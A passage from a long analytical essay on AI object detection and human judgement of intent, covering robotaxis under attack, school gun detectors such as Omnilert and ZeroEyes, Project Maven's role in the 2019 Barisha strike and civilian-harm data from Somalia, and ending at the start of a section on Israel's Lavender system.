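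Waymo also cites its crash record. In its letter to Markey, it reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This is a strong argument for the service as a whole, and yielding to people probably contributes to the low crash rate. But a crash rate does not measure how well the car protects passengers from an assault.

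Riders disagree about how safe they are. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy of not intervening. Amina Green, apparently the rider in the 2024 video, felt like "a sitting duck", but she concluded Waymo was still safer than ride-hailing services, whose drivers had sometimes made her uncomfortable. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, said he felt safe even when five men on e-bikes surrounded his car in Los Angeles and banged on the windows for about five minutes. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet.

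These reactions partly depend on what each rider compares the car with. Fulop imagined a driver who would have got him away, while Green was thinking of drivers she had met. A locked car with no stranger at the wheel is an advantage on most nights, but much less of one when somebody is breaking the windscreen.

Sorman-Nilsson was also reassured that cameras were recording the men, but passengers cannot count on getting the footage. Waymo refused to release Watson's footage, saying that he had given no proper legal justification. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges over the damaged car.

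### Getting away without judging intent

The table lists only two choices, waiting or driving at someone. The car could also leave by a path that keeps it a safe distance from everyone, which would not require knowing who was hostile.

Reversing is the obvious way to do this, and the cars can reverse out of danger. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a car backing up to make room before it rejoined traffic. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* (2026) describes a car that reversed through a lowered crossing barrier on 17 November 2026 to get off the tracks, damaging the barrier.

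Reversing would not have worked in every attack. Five men surrounded Sorman-Nilsson's car, Watson's attackers climbed onto his, and Amina V. can be heard telling the men in front of hers that they are holding up traffic. Reversing might have helped Fulop, whose attacker kept moving from window to window, if the road behind was clear. An automatic rule would also be easy to abuse. If the car backed away from anyone who stood too close for too long, a prankster could make it reverse down the street.

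That problem would be smaller if a rider could press a button telling the car to leave, in either direction, as soon as it had a path clear of people. The rider would supply the information about hostility that the rule now leaves out. A mistaken press would do little harm, because the car would still keep its distance from everyone. This seems to me the most promising remedy. It would have spared Amina V. the wait after the men had gone, although it would not help a passenger whose car is completely surrounded.

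Remote control is harder to do safely. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car at 2 mph, but the company built it to get cars out of the lanes of high-speed roads and, as of February 2026, had never used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff have more control. According to the company's letter to Markey, they can nudge a car forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. An attacker could walk alongside a car moving at 2 mph but would have to run to keep up with one moving at 10 mph.

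Remote staff can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Markey's office on these companies' use of remote workers, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Its software was supposed to reject dangerous advice but did not, so that check cannot be the only protection for a person standing near the bumper.

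A person at the scene can sometimes take over the driving. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who moved an unresponsive Waymo after a shooting in Austin, Texas. He scanned a code on the car to reach the company, got into the front seat and drove to a nearby garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes. That is fast enough to be useful once the police are there, but Fulop's attacker had already moved away when they arrived. Giving passengers the same control would be risky, since some take a taxi because they are drunk or cannot drive.

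### What had changed by late 2026

Watson's experience suggests that Waymo's policy changed little between January and May 2026. On 28 April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that begin to address parts of the problem, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must give first responders access to a manual override and answer their calls within 30 seconds. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised. Those reports could eventually replace some of the invented figures in the table if they distinguish attacks from breakdowns.

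The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, addresses attackers more directly. Every company must have a passenger safety plan, and Waymo sought approval for an updated one in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), dated 28 January. In a letter of 14 August, CPUC (2026) said that such a plan must describe how the company will respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, "such as hostile individuals".

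*Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision on robotaxi rules, followed on 4 September. It covered exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but did not list attacks on occupied cars among its issues. The existing requirement therefore makes companies plan for hostile people without specifying how the car should respond. As worded, it might be met by a plan to keep the doors locked and wait for the police.

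## School gun detectors: seeing a weapon and judging a threat

Several American companies sell software that scans footage from a school's existing security cameras for guns, so that staff and police can act before anyone fires. Omnilert, a Virginia company, says more than 600 schools have its Gun Detect software. ZeroEyes, a competitor, says it has customers in 48 states.

A school gun detector can bring armed police to a child who threatens nobody. Sometimes this happens because the software mislabels an object, such as a phone, as a gun. But the software can also correctly detect a gun on someone who means no harm, such as a police officer.

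### From video frame to police call

Companies usually train a detector on a large set of images, including pictures of people holding guns. Once installed, the software searches video frames for people and the objects around them, and estimates how likely each object is to be a firearm. If the score reaches a threshold, the image goes to a human reviewer at the company. Lowering the threshold catches more guns but also flags more harmless objects, such as umbrellas.

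With Omnilert, a reviewer who agrees with the software's detection sends the school an image, a short video and the camera's location. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the Maryland district's safety office then validates or cancels the alert, and calls the police only after validating it. Principals get the same alerts for information only. ZeroEyes says its reviewers, who are military and police veterans, contact the police themselves, often within 3 to 5 seconds.

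In the one case where a score is public, it was the probability that a firearm was present. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes the software more broadly, writing that it "assesses the likelihood of a threat". The school wants to know whether the person holding the gun is dangerous, but people have to judge that themselves. They may have only a picture and a few seconds of video, and may not know who the student is.

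### A crisp packet, two stage props and a clarinet

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Omnilert's software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present, according to a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026. The company's reviewer agreed and forwarded the alert. Police later handcuffed and searched the boys.

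Omnilert's spokesman told The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, that the bag of chips looked like a gun in the image because of the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. He said it still looked like a gun to most people who knew it wasn't one. Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot check either description.

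Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the packet. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The popular account, in which a computer mistakes a crisp packet for a pistol, is therefore slightly incomplete. The label was still wrong, and the officials who reviewed the picture for the district saw that within two minutes.

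The label was much closer to the truth at St. John Fisher University in Pittsford, New York, in June 2024. The university's software sent an alert at 5:54 pm about guns in an auditorium. Sheriff's deputies and campus security found two prop guns that students were using in a rehearsal, as Campus Safety's *St. John Fisher* (2024) reports, and the lockdown ended about 15 minutes after the alert. Prop makers want their guns to look real, so software that labels one "gun" has done more or less what its buyers asked, and the mistake was to treat the prop as a threat.

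A rehearsal schedule would have been more useful here than a better detector. At the nearby University of Rochester, the UR International Theatre Program's *Procedure for Working with the UR Dept. of Public Safety* requires production staff to tell campus security in advance about any show that needs realistic weapons, and to send an itemised list of the props once they have them. The list needs to be specific because a standing instruction to ignore guns in the auditorium would also cover an attacker who walked in with one.

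Schools have many other harmless objects that resemble weapons. Education Week (2025) describes alerts in the Robinson school district for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre sword and a rifle belonging to a colour guard, a team that performs with flags and mock weapons. ZeroEyes (2024) says it detects toy guns "nearly every day". Its stated policy is to notify the school about a prop or toy without starting an emergency response, which is sensible as long as the reviewer recognises the object.

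On 9 December 2025, a ZeroEyes reviewer did not recognise a student's clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the company alerted police to a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon that he was holding like a shouldered rifle. The school locked down while an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers looked at the image again and told the officer that the rifle might be a musical instrument. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that the officer found the student, with his clarinet, in the band room where pupils were hiding. He was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas dress-up day, and his costume included a tactical vest, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*.

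The software mislabeled an object, as at Kenwood, but the reviewers also seem to have been judging the threat. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said that the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad". Camouflage and a shooting stance do little to help a reviewer tell a clarinet from a gun, but they are evidence about what the person holding it might do. An object detector leaves out that evidence, and in this case the evidence misled the reviewers. A tactical vest in a school corridor is alarming on most days but much less so on a dress-up day, and a reviewer at the company's headquarters would not know about the dress-up day unless someone told them.

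The school also inferred an intention from the student's pose. The principal's letter asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". The student told police he hadn't realised he was holding the clarinet in a way that could set off an alert.

### Why most alerts are harmless

Armed attackers are so rare that most alerts will be about harmless people, however good the detector is at finding guns. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large school district's cameras record two armed attackers in a year, 300 harmless people with real guns, props or realistic toys, and a million harmless people holding something else, such as a phone or a clarinet. The detector flags 95% of guns and realistic replicas, and 0.1% of other objects. The last column shows a detector that flags every gun and realistic replica and nothing else.

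| Person on camera | Number a year | Alerts from the detector | Alerts with no labelling mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a gun | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Harmless person with a gun or realistic replica | 300 | 285 | 300 |
| Harmless person with another object | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,302 | 1,286.9 | 302 |

Only about one alert in 677 concerns an attacker. Removing every labelling mistake cuts the number of alerts by more than three-quarters, but 300 of the remaining 302, or 99.3%, still concern harmless people. More training on pictures of guns will not remove those alerts, because the software has labelled them correctly. The example assumes two armed attackers a year, far more than almost any district faces, so the real proportion of harmless alerts would probably be even higher.

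The figures from Baltimore County show a similar pattern. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, fewer than 4 in 10,000 objects the software flagged required a call to the police.

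The students' lawsuit cites this investigation to support its claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, that claim goes too far, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The published figure counts crisp packets and toy pistols together. If the district recorded what each object turned out to be, it would know how much it could gain from a better detector and how much from better information about who is carrying what.

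None of these figures measures how often the software misses a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, aged 16, at Antioch High School in Nashville. Omnilert's system was running but gave no alert before the gunfire. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the company has said that the gunman was too far from the cameras for an accurate reading. If so, the cameras did not capture enough detail to identify the gun, and a lower alert threshold might not have helped. A survivor sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026, arguing that Omnilert did not adequately disclose such limits.

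ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many it missed. Independent data are scarce, and Blad (2026) notes in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* that no federal agency tracks which schools use AI detection.

### How a cancelled alert still brought the police

At Kenwood, the people responsible for checking the alert correctly cancelled it. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 pm, and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a county police representative had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. Under the district's rules, the response should have ended then.

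But the alert had gone to 15 people, including the school's principal. According to The Banner, she opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text announcing a cancellation. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after hours, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

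The alert lost information as people passed it on. The lawsuit alleges that the principal forwarded a screenshot, which would have shown what the camera recorded at 7:04 but not that three people had since dismissed the alert. By the time the first officer set out, the software's disputed guess had become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which gave the officer no reason to expect a teenager with a snack.

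*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the students' account of what followed. Eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the four boys and handcuffed them all. Afterwards, one officer thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". The police department has said its officers responded proportionately to the information they had. That may well be true, but ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police, and one of them had helped to cancel it.

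The district promised more training and accepted the inspector general's recommendations. These included reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes on its page *Omnilert* that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. These changes would probably be a stronger safeguard than training, because they would work even if a worried principal missed a text message.

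Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its head of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner that the district had had no false positives. In most cases, he can send the principal a picture of a student and ask who it is, then call the parents if, for example, the child was playing with a toy weapon. This makes better use of principals, who know the students but aren't gun experts. Charles County is a smaller district, though, and the arrangement depends on the security team being available whenever an alert comes in.

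Allen and his friends are black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it analyzes moving objects and not a person's race. That doesn't rule out bias, because a detector that never records race can still make more mistakes with some skin tones than others. Comparing false alerts between groups of students would test for this, but it would not show whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which Davis also questions.

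### The case for sending the police anyway

Alaimo denies that ZeroEyes made a mistake over the clarinet, saying "That was better to dispatch [police] than not dispatch." He says that superintendents and police chiefs want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". Some parents agree. Kylee Ciullo, whose local school was Lawton Chiles, told WKMG News 6 that the system had done its job and complained that people were joking about the clarinet without knowing about the costume.

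In the invented district, sending police to every alert would mean about 676 needless responses for each attacker flagged. Suppose one in 10,000 of those responses ended with the police killing someone. The system would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it saved one life for every 14 attackers it flagged. A long list of false alarms is therefore not enough to show that a school should switch its detector off.

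But the calculation leaves out some of the harm false alarms can do. Allen went into therapy and stopped using the benches where police had found him. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, a training organisation, told The Washington Post that repeated false reports could cause "alarm fatigue", which may slow the response to a real threat. The benefit also depends on detectors flagging real attackers early enough for the police to stop them, and there is little public evidence that they do.

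Human review may also protect students less than the vendors suggest. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a reviewer who sees a computer's gun alert and knows that seconds may be critical will tend to agree with it. At both Kenwood and Lawton Chiles, the company's reviewer confirmed the alert, but people who looked at the image later saw the mistake. The same worry applies to brief human review of targets in war.

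Omnilert says its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. The Education Week opinion article *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025) replies that if pointing guns at a child with a snack counts as success, the systems themselves are in question. Omnilert can fairly say that the district cancelled the alert and then failed to act on its own cancellation. The company's own reviewer is harder to defend, because the reviewer was supposed to catch this sort of error and instead passed it on.

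Alaimo's choice between sending the police and not sending them also leaves out what the police know when they arrive. At Lawton Chiles, someone kept examining the image after the officer had set out, and the officer received the correction during the search. At Kenwood, the alert had been corrected 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but the officers who drew their guns never received the correction. A district can send the police quickly and still tell them that the report came from software, whether anyone has confirmed it, and what else the object might be.

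### State bills and the Kenwood lawsuit

Baltimore County kept its detectors after the Kenwood incident. Less than three weeks later, on 7 November 2025, another alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same district, where they found no threat, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school that had agreed to help train a different product, Wi-AI, switched it off after it kept flagging everyday items.

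Lawmakers have mostly been debating whether to require detectors. By late March 2026, Georgia's House had passed a bill that would make every public school screen for weapons at its entrances, and legislators in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar bills. Georgia's bill would let schools use ordinary metal detectors, but most of the debate there concerned AI systems that combine cameras with electromagnetic sensors. These systems can detect weapons that a camera alone can't. On 6 March, police in Nashville arrested a student after an AI detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack.

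But entrance scanners make similar mistakes. Blad reports repeated false alarms over spiral-bound notebooks, water bottles and instrument cases, and some districts have students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, warns that schools that lower the sensitivity to reduce false alarms risk missing guns and knives.

The Kenwood students are asking for damages and a court order that would stop the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

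## Project Maven: vehicle detection and the 2019 strike at Barisha

Project Maven is the US military's best-known programme for finding targets with AI. Its software picks out objects in drone video and shows them to people, who decide what to do, much as a school gun detector does with security footage. On 26 October 2019, US aircraft fired on a van near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two men and blowing off a third man's right hand. Maven had reportedly just detected a vehicle there that human observers had missed. The survivor says he and his friends were labourers driving home from an olive press.

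A "vehicle" label was correct for the van, but the soldiers nearby could not learn from that label who was inside or why the van was coming towards them.

### What Maven's labels record

The Pentagon approved Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, describes the demonstration that helped win approval. A start-up had trained a model on drone footage to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Manson writes in an excerpt in Breaking Defense (2026) that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, and his backers also wanted from the outset to use AI to target people and objects.

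A model trained to recognise objects such as people and vehicles marks them in the video. Early users typically saw Maven's detections in the program they already used to watch drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current version, a platform from the data company Palantir that puts yellow boxes around detections. Analysts check the labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order an attack. The platform is therefore a *decision-support system*, software that proposes targets or actions for a human to approve or reject.

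In a Carnegie Endowment interview, Manson compared the labelling to a commercial tool that tags a James Bond motorbike chase with words such as "motorbike", "vehicle" and "basket". "It is simply just identifying what is in front of you," she said.

A box marked "vehicle" gives a type and location and, over several frames, a direction and speed. It does not record who is inside, whether they belong to an armed group, or whether they know there are soldiers down the road. Finer labels, such as "panel van", would not help much, because an aerial picture of a closed van at night does not contain that information either. Intercepted communications might contain it, and by 2024 the US command for the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into its Maven platform. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, but the military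 added those models years after Barisha.

Early versions of Maven also made many ordinary labelling mistakes. Special operators in Somalia received it at the end of 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it could sometimes help, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Its detections were still wrong more than half the time. At Barisha, however, the detection was correct and the problem came later.

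### The van at Barisha

US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, and most of their surveillance was pointed at it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars that draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected the vehicle in which Barakat Ahmad Barakat and his friends were driving through Barisha. The ground commander then called in the attack.

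Almost nothing else has been published about the software's part. The public record does not show what label Maven gave the van, with what confidence, or whether the commander knew that software had found it. Shabibi calls the strike an "AI-powered attack", which seems too strong, because the software found a vehicle, and a person judged it hostile and ordered the strike.

The military's account comes from a 2020 Pentagon report that NPR sued to obtain (*Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties*, 2023). At 11:26 pm, troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned onto the road to Baghdadi's compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead. It drove 165 metres along that road before an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. The van kept going, and the aircraft hit it. The three men ran,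 and US forces fired at them again.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent". His forces had some reason for alarm, because they had just been fighting at that junction and the van was about 180 metres from the troops by the time of the warning shots. But Barakat says that the road was the shortest way to his village, so the van would have taken the same turn whether it carried labourers going home or fighters coming to help Baghdadi.

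A warning shot is supposed to help soldiers judge a driver's intent, because a harmless driver will stop and an attacker may not. But it works only if the harmless driver has time to stop. NPR calculated that even at 15 mph, the driver had two or three seconds to react, on an unlit road. Most drivers would probably have kept going, whatever their intent. The soldiers' conclusion therefore fails the test that Devitt borrows from Nozick, since they would very likely have reached it whoever was in the van.

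At the same speed, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres before the warning. Shots at the start of that stretch would have given the driver ten times as long to respond, and if he had still kept coming, that would have been much better evidence of an attack. According to the report, troops had also fired two volleys near the village earlier to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says he and his friends saw no such warning.

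Several of the military's other reasons for calling the men hostile did not survive its own review.

| What US officials said | What the documents and later statements show |
|---|---|
| Initial reports said that the van fired on US helicopters | An official wrote in a 2020 email that there was no shooting from the van |
| A second explosion indicated weapons on board | The Pentagon report could not establish what the explosion was |
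| The men were "unlawful enemy belligerents" | An analyst recommended a top-secret annex to support this, if the intelligence existed; US Central Command found no record of one |

The Pentagon still concluded that it had harmed no civilians. It questioned Barakat's truthfulness but apparently never contacted him. In its review, it also treated the claim as less credible because photographs of the van had no metadata, the embedded record of when and where a picture was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by an Airwars employee, notes that WhatsApp and Facebook strip this information automatically. Airwars had found no demand for metadata in 93 earlier requests for information from the military.

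Barakat's account is better supported. NPR (2019) found that photographs of shrapnel and the damaged van supported it, and the Zomia Center, which represents him, has receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before the strike. The receipts do not prove what he was doing that night. But the military has published no evidence that the men were fighters beyond a judgement made in seconds, so the best reading is that they were civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation and has never released the results.

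Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who has studied civilian casualties, calls the strike a misidentification. That fairly describes the human decision, but the software had probably identified the van correctly. Maven may have drawn attention to a van that would otherwise have passed unnoticed. Or the troops might have noticed it anyway, but later, when it was closer and they had even less time to warn its occupants. Early detection could have protected Barakat if someone had used the extra seconds to stop the van.

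### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike can't show whether Maven generally makes civilian deaths more or less likely. The Airwars analysis, which The Intercept co-published on 18 November 2026, examines this question using data from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. It compares the civilian harm Airwars recorded from alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with the two years after. The first three rows below are Airwars' figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from the first two.

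| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19.

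The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also weak evidence of a real change. About nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. If every strike had carried the same independent risk in both periods, a difference in share at least this large would still appear by chance roughly one time in four.

The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed a few months before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the designation had made "a huge difference".

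Strikes were already rising before Maven could have had much effect. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number the year before. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. This suggests that the increase was due more to the White House than to Maven, although the count combines the two countries and does not give the increase in Somalia alone.

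December 2017 is an imprecise dividing line for other reasons too. Airwars' "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules, and its "after" period includes the time when the operators had switched Maven off. Nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. In its version of the analysis, The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases.

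The figures therefore do not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, but civilian harm did not visibly fall after it arrived, which is a problem for anyone who cites it as a proven protection. Even so, harm might have risen further without the software. A much better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon would have to release its records of which strikes used it.

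### Kabul and Minab

Two other US strikes that commentators often cite as warnings about AI targeting are not good examples of an object label hiding someone's intentions.

In August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Observers had watched him load water jugs into his car and believed that they were explosives. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that an algorithm may have matched his behaviour to the pattern of a car bomb attack, but concedes that it is impossible to know how the military selected the target. Kraus says that the strike was carried out without Maven's help. The programme was active in Kabul at the time, but *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, describes it being used to estimate the size of the crowd at the airfield.

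No published evidence shows that other AI took part either, and people can make this mistake without it. The Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Loading heavy containers into a car looks much the same whether they hold water or explosives, and observers who already suspect a bomb may take it as confirmation. As at Barisha, the military claimed that a second explosion had followed the strike, and it later admitted this was wrong.

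One member of the Maven team argued that Google's withdrawal from the project in 2018, after employee protests, delayed the use of AI on drone cameras, and that the ten Afghans would have lived without that delay. He may be partly right, since software that spotted children near the car in time might have led someone to call off the strike. But a detector that labelled the objects "container" would not have shown what was in them.

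A different kind of failure occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. According to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separated it from the compound by 2016.

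Outdated data seems to have been the main fault. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says the site was still listed as a military facility, as it had been years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

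Minab was therefore a misclassification. Targeting staff have a category for schools, but this school was listed under another. The evidence needed to correct the record was visible from above, and the United States already had it. Linking the two databases might have saved the school, but it would not have helped Barakat, because no one could have seen from above why the van was on the road.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven platform to flag old or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data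 or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Each side may have assumed that the other was checking. Showing when someone last verified each target would at least have made the age of the record hard to miss.

Early coverage raised the question of whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had picked the school. Kevin Baker (2026) argues in *Kill Chain* that almost none of that discussion related to reality, because the targeting ran on Maven. He separates the two a little too sharply, since CSIS says that Claude supplied Maven's language-model features. But there is no reported finding that Claude selected the school. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July 2026 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The review was still unpublished in September, so the account of what went wrong rests largely on what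 unnamed officials told reporters.

### The case that these tools protect civilians

Cukor told Manson that the problem with war had always been the humans, who are inefficient and get tired, and he believed they could do better with help from machines. Some evidence supports the narrower claim that software detects things people miss. *Point, click, destroy* describes a test in which Maven found a man in less than a second, while a human observer had needed 40 seconds. If the man is a civilian near a target, finding him sooner could save his life.

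Palantir has built tools for this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the military's global no-strike list, and commanders can add other sources, such as phone locations or recent videos from aid groups. Another tool looks for signs of civilians who are only passing through, and a targeting officer confirms or rejects what it finds. This approach is sensible because it adds information that the drone's camera does not capture. But it depends on someone choosing good sources, and the magazine notes that the no-strike list itself can be out of date.

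David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, calls such tools "very, very useful". He argues that delay can also do harm, since restrictive rules once led the US to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asks. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, agrees that AI could improve the military's record, but sees a tension between acting quickly and checking thoroughly for civilians.

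The evidence for these benefits consists mostly of demonstrations, tests and anecdotes, and none of it measures whether fewer civilians die when commanders use the tools. CSIS says the Maven platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but its measurements concern speed and staffing. In one exercise, a team of about 20 matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff.

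A tool can also make each strike safer and still increase the total number of civilian deaths. According to CSIS, the US used the Maven platform to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven. With ten times as many strikes, the average harm from each would have to fall by 90% to keep the total the same. Faster strikes might save lives overall by ending a war sooner, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the fighting in Iran was still going on almost nine months later.

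Speed can also weaken the human check. One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That pace may be fine for confirming that an object is a truck, but it is a poor way to decide whether the people inside are fighters, because the officer needs time to find information that is not in the box on the screen. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

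*A Feasible Precaution Ignored* mainly argues for teaching targeting software to recognise protective emblems, but it also proposes that Congress make the Pentagon disclose which algorithms played a part in any incident of civilian harm, including those that only support human decisions. That would help, but researchers would also need to know which strikes that harmed no civilians used AI, so that they could compare rates of harm with and without it. Official information has instead become scarcer. The US command for Africa stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

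## Lavender: what the label "operative" covered in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military data tool. Intelligence officers who used it in Gaza say that it scored almost every resident on how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war a high enough score could put a man on a list for bombing. The Israel Defense Forces deny using it this way. Lavender's reported label, "operative", already includes a judgement about whom soldiers may kill, whereas Project Maven's software labels objects such as vehicles, and people have to judge who is inside.

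The account comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published on 3 April 2024. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Abraham names none of the six, so outsiders cannot check their roles or what they saw. At least two of them defended relying on the system, which makes it less likely that all six simply wanted to discredit it.

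### From known members to a score

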